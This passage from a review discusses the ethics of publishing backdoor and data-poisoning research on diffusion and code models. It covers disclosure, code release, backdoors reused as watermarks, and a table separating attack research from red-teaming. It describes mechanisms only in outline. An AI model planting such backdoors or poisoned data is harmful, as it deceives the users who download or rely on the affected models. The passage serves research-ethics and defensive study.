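Outright objections to releasing attack code seem rare. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) come closest in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, a review of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language models. They found that 51 percent didn't discuss ethics and none reported warning the affected company before publication. By that standard, Chou and colleagues did better than many by admitting that others could misuse BadDiffusion.

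Lent and colleagues think secrecy gives a false sense of security. They recommend releasing demonstration code where appropriate, because attackers will find the time to rebuild an attack and defenders often won't. But if the code is too dangerous to release, they want researchers to consider whether to publish the attack at all. They also cite a finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

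Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor before they publish. Lent and colleagues suggest doing so 60 to 90 days before publication so that the vendor can prepare a fix. This works less well for backdoors because there is no single product to fix. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) gives this as the reason coordinated disclosure doesn't apply to its attack. Lent and colleagues would still want researchers to try to warn the providers of open models or the platforms that host them. A warning could at least help a hosting platform prepare a scanner.

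Some researchers publish only part of their work or attach conditions to it:

- *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models* keeps the poisoned datasets and backdoored models private.
- *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), which measures how well existing backdoors hide, comes with code meant only for systems that the user owns or has permission to test.
- *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) promises attack code under a responsible-use licence.

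Keeping the backdoored models private is more useful than attaching conditions of use, which won't stop a criminal. If the models are private, nobody can download one by mistake or upload it under another name. The drawback is that other researchers have to train their own.

BadDiffusion's code has been public for more than three years, and there is no confirmed case of a backdoored image generator in circulation. This is only weak evidence that the release was harmless, but the benefit to defenders is clear. The balance of risk and benefit could be different for a LoRA attack with a common trigger word, because it is easier to spread and model hubs have no good way to detect it. But withholding code probably protects less than it used to, because AI agents can now do much of the technical work.

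### The same mechanism as a watermark

The technique can also be seen as neutral, since a model's owner can use a secret trigger as a watermark. According to VentureBeat, recent work on watermarks for diffusion models helped inspire BadDiffusion, and the researchers wanted to know whether someone could use the same methods for harm.

A backdoor used as a watermark doesn't need to be as reliable as one used for an attack. Suppose a thief fine-tunes a stolen model until the owner's secret trigger works only 10 percent of the time. An attacker with a single chance would usually fail, but an owner who can run the model 50 times has a 99.5 percent chance of getting the target image at least once. If the target is an unusual image that no other model would produce, one success is strong evidence that the model was stolen.

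A backdoor used as a watermark does not prove ownership. Trigger inversion can find inputs that make even a clean model behave oddly, so a dishonest person could search someone else's model for such an input and present it as a watermark. To prevent this, the owner could deposit a dated record of the trigger and target before releasing the model.

A thief could also add a second watermark to the stolen copy and claim to be the owner. The Hydra experiments, in which hundreds of backdoors worked in one model, suggest that both watermarks could survive. The real owner could then produce the original, which contains only the first watermark. The thief couldn't produce a copy with only the second watermark without removing the first.

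Whether a defence is good or bad also depends on who planted the trigger. A method that removes unknown backdoors protects a user from an attacker, but it lets someone who steals a model erase the watermark its owner planted as a backdoor.

The mathematics is therefore neutral, but the main experiments on BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion evaluate an attack. They measure whether a backdoored model would pass a user's quality check and then produce the attacker's image. A study of watermarks would need to measure how often the method leads to false accusations against developers and whether the mark survives a thief's attempts to remove it.

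### Five tests

Five questions help to distinguish attack research from red-teaming. The table gives the answers for the two papers by Chou and colleagues, Nightshade and the BackdoorDM benchmark.

| Question | BadDiffusion | VillanDiffusion | Nightshade | BackdoorDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it examine a real system? | Partly: public models that the researchers backdoored | Partly: mostly public models that the researchers backdoored | Partly: public models, updated in the ordinary way on poisoned data | Partly: public models that the researchers backdoored |
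| Do the researchers tell an owner? | No sign of it | No sign of it | Unclear; the tool is meant for use against owners | Unclear; the attacks were already published |
| Does it test a defence? | Yes, pruning and clipping | Yes, clipping | Yes, data filters and retraining | Yes, several |
| Does it estimate likelihood? | No, it argues only that the attack is practical | No | No | No |
| Do the researchers weigh release? | Briefly, by admitting possible misuse | They include an ethics statement | They justify it as a deterrent | Unclear |

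The questions about a real system and its owner matter most because they distinguish red-teaming from other attack research. Nearly all good security research tests defences. A red team can do useful work without estimating likelihood, which is part of risk assessment. Researchers should weigh the effects of publication whatever they call their work.

BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion are best described as attack research with a defensive purpose. Both meet the criterion on defences, but neither examines an organisation's real safeguards or shows any sign that its findings were reported to someone who could improve them. VillanDiffusion can still fairly be called a red-teaming tool because others can use it to test their own checks.

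Nightshade is more literally an attack, since Shan and colleagues want artists to use it against real companies. Yet developers can learn more about their existing practice from Nightshade than from BadDiffusion, because Nightshade works with an ordinary training procedure and so exploits a weakness that already existed. BackdoorDM is a benchmark, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is different from benchmarking because benchmarks measure harms that are already known.

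The experiments in *Customization under Fire* come much closer to red-teaming, because Chen and colleagues tested the real safeguards of two sharing platforms and told both about the weakness. The researchers weren't working for the platforms, so their experiments would still fall short of the cybersecurity definition unless the platforms had given permission.

### What depends on the label

The label affects what reviewers and editors should ask for. They can reasonably expect a paper that presents itself as red-teaming to name the system, say who received the findings and propose a fix. Feffer and colleagues list questions for this purpose, including whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker and who is responsible for the fix. A paper on a new attack can be valuable without answering all of these questions, as long as it doesn't claim to have tested a product.

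Legal risk should depend more on what researchers do than on whether they call it attack research or red-teaming. Planting a backdoor in one's own copy of a public model carries little legal risk, whereas uploading that copy to a hub where strangers might download it could carry much more. Lent and colleagues explain that in the United States, the protection for good-faith security research comes from 2022 Justice Department guidelines rather than from a law. The guidelines tell prosecutors not to bring charges, so some of this research may still be illegal. They also don't prevent a company from suing.

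Funding is a better reason to be careful with the term "red-teaming". *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* calls for more public money for AI security because companies may invest too little in it. General research on attacks is a good use of that money, since everyone can learn from it. A company's red-teaming budget is meant for testing its own products, which would go untested if the company spent it all on general research. Likewise, a developer with a legal duty to test its own model couldn't meet that duty by citing general research such as VillanDiffusion.

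The label also changes how people read the results. The BadDiffusion experiments show that someone who retrains Google's model can make it unsafe, which is a reason to be careful about where a copy comes from. Someone who hears that a red team broke Google's image generator would probably conclude instead that Google released an unsafe model.

Whether the work is called attack research or red-teaming doesn't affect the success rates, how useful the code is to an attacker, or how likely an attack is. Someone assessing the risk can therefore use the measurements without deciding which name is right.
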